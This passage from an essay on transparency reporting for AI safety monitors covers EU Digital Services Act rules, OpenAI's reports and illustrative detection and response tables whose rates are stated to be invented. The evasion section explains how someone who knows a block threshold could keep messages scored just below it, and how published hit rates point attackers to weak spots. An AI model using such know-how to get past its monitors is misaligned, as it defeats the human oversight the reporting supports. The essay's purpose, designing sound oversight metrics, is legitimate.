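Other fields record who reported the content and which restriction the platform applied. *Trading nuance for scale?* examines 439 million statements from eight very large platforms and finds that the platforms enforced the vast majority of decisions automatically. That finding describes the platforms' response, but the database can't show how accurate their detection was, because a platform files a statement only when it restricts something. The database therefore omits harmful posts that nobody noticed and flagged posts that moderators left alone.

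Platforms must also publish regular reports. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) lists removals, appeals, the use of automation and the speed of intervention among their contents. Article 15(1)(e) of the Act also requires indicators of the accuracy and possible rate of error of automated tools. But for blocks in the 100,000-action example, "rate of error" could mean the 17% of blocks that are wrong, the 0.003% of harmless actions that the system blocks, or the 84% of bad actions that it doesn't block. A law must specify which rate to report if the figures are to be comparable.

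OpenAI also reports under the Act, and its report for 2024 described its automated detection methods separately from the two areas in which it acts automatically. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company breaks down its actions by type of violation, method of detection and type of restriction. The letter cites Article 15(1)(e) but gives no error rate, and it directs readers to accompanying spreadsheets for the data.

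The letter also shows how counting rules can distort a response total. One piece of content can lead to several actions. OpenAI also counts warnings as suspensions of service, so someone who read that category as the number of suspended users would overestimate how severe the response was. The services covered include ChatGPT and the video generator Sora but not OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, so the law's separate fields do not yet cover Codex's monitors.

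### Two tables for one month

An AI company could report detection in one table and the response in another. The tables below do this for 30 days of the 100,000-action example. In them, reviewers stop 90% of the bad actions sent to them and wrongly refuse 2% of the harmless ones. These rates are invented, as are the version numbers, coverage, delay and appeals. The ranges show where an estimate from a month with this many actions would usually fall.

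| Detection | Entry |
|---|---|
| Detector | Version 4.2, unchanged all month |
| Coverage | 3,000,000 actions, or 99.9% of the total; excludes local test setups |
| Base rate | 0.10% (0.08% to 0.12%), or about 3,000 bad actions |
| Hit rate, score of 2 or higher | 84% (74% to 96%) |
| Hit rate, score of 3 or higher | 50% (43% to 59%) |
| Hit rate, score of 4 or higher | 16% (14% to 19%) |
| False-alarm rate, score of 2 or higher | 2.27% (2.26% to 2.29%) |
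| False-alarm rate, score of 3 or higher | 0.135% (0.131% to 0.139%) |
| False-alarm rate, score of 4 or higher | 0.0032% (0.0025% to 0.0038%) |
| Audit method | A second team checked all actions scoring 3 or higher, a random 10% of those from 2 to 3 and a random 1% of those below 2 |

| Response | Entry |
|---|---|
| Response rule | Version 7, unchanged all month |
| Allowed without a log entry | 2,929,294 actions |
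| Logged | 65,160 actions |
| Sent to a reviewer | 4,975 actions, of which reviewers refused 1,001 |
| Blocked | 571 actions |
| Delay | Median wait of 11 minutes for a review |
| Overrides | Staff reversed 60 blocks after users appealed |
| Wrongful blocks | 95 blocks (17%), plus 79 wrongful refusals by reviewers |
| Harm after a flag | 1,126 bad actions ran, causing about $1.1 million of damage |

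A second team has to do the audit. If the reviewers' own decisions served as labels, every bad action they approved would count as harmless, and neither table would show their misses. The report also has to list overrides separately from wrongful blocks. Users successfully appealed 60 blocks, but 95 were wrong, so a company that counted only successful appeals would miss more than a third of its wrongful blocks.

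If the operator changes only the response rule, the figures in the detection table should stay within their ranges, unless users or agents adapt to the change. Version numbers let a reader check this. DMARC reports similarly let a domain owner compare the result of an email check with what the receiver did with the message.

A third table combines the two. An action counts as flagged if it scored 2 or higher, and as stopped if the system blocked it or a reviewer refused it.

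| | Bad actions | Harmless actions | Where to look if many bad actions fall here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and stopped | 1,398 | 174 | Why so many people or agents attempt them |
| Flagged but not stopped | 1,126 | 68,008 | The response rule, or the reviewers |
| Not flagged but stopped | 0 | 0 | The other safeguard that stopped them |
| Not flagged and not stopped | 476 | 2,928,818 | The detector, or the lowest threshold |

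The third row is empty here, but a real system might have entries in it, such as blocks that follow a timeout.

More than twice as many bad actions ran after a flag as ran without one. Of the 1,126 that ran after a flag, 1,024 were among the 65,160 actions that the system only logged, and reviewers had approved the other 102. A newspaper might wrongly conclude that the operator ignored all 1,126 warnings. At the costs assumed earlier, sending every logged action to review would cost about $4.9 million and avert about $0.9 million of harm. The table shows where harm gets through, but the operator still has to work out whether stopping it is worth the cost.

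The estimate of 476 is also much less certain than the other counts of bad actions, because it is based on about five found in the 1% sample. An audit of that size would usually give an estimate between 100 and 900.

### Evasion, cost and the demand for a single number

Publishing thresholds could help people evade a monitor. Someone who knew that the system blocked at a score of 4 and could test messages against a similar model might keep each message's score just below 4. But a public report can give the hit rate "at the review level" and leave out the threshold, the instructions and the list of rules.

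Hit rates can be sensitive too, because an attacker who saw a low rate for one kind of misconduct would know what to try. The company could publish such a figure after repairing the weakness, or after six months, and give the full version to a regulator at once. OpenAI already separates public from private information this way. It calls the safeguards section of the GPT-5.4 card a public summary of an internal report that contains details attackers could use.

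European law now provides a way to check part of OpenAI's business confidentially. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, report that the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, placing it in the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act. The law firm Pinsent Masons says that these services must undergo independent audits every year and that regulators can make them disclose data. An auditor could examine the thresholds and individual cases, then publicly confirm that the published rates follow from them.

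If a company delays publishing a detector's hit rate by six months, it may have replaced the detector by then, and if it gives the rate only to a regulator, users can't act on any weakness the rate reveals. Response counts reveal much less to an attacker than hit rates do, so a company has little reason to delay them.

Labeling is a heavier burden. The audits in the example add 1,193 checks a day, which would occupy five people full time at two minutes per check. They also require staff to read work that the monitor classified as harmless. OpenAI limits human review of its internal agents to interactions that look problematic, partly to protect privacy, and a random audit would weaken that protection.

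A company could reduce both burdens by auditing one month a year, or by drawing the sample from accounts that have agreed to it, as Anthropic did. People who agree may behave differently from those who don't, so the report should say where the sample came from. A language model could also review the sample first, with people checking a random selection of the cases it flagged and the cases it cleared. A company that can't do even this should enter "unknown" for the hit rate rather than leave the row out, because a reader might otherwise mistake the share of confirmed flags for a measure of how much the monitor catches.

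The report should also include an end-to-end figure, because many readers will only want to know how much harm the whole system prevents, and neither the detection table nor the response table shows this. In the example, the system stopped 1,398 of about 3,000 bad actions, or 47%, and prevented about 48% of the damage they would have done.

The end-to-end figure can't replace the two tables, because it can stay level while the monitor gets worse. Suppose an update cuts d′ from 3 to 2.5, and the operator lowers the review threshold from 3 to 2.5 to compensate. If reviewers still catch 90% of the bad actions they see, the system stops 46% of all bad actions, almost the same as before. But reviews rise from 166 to about 660 a day, and most of the extra reviews are of harmless actions. The end-to-end figure wouldn't show this until the reviewers could no longer keep up.

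For some responses, nobody can confidently calculate an end-to-end figure. If OpenAI refers a user to the police and no attack follows, the referral may have prevented one, or the user may never have intended one. The company can still report how many accounts its systems flagged, how many its staff read, how many met the referral rule and how many it referred. It could add what police later told it about those cases, as long as it also reported how many it heard nothing about.
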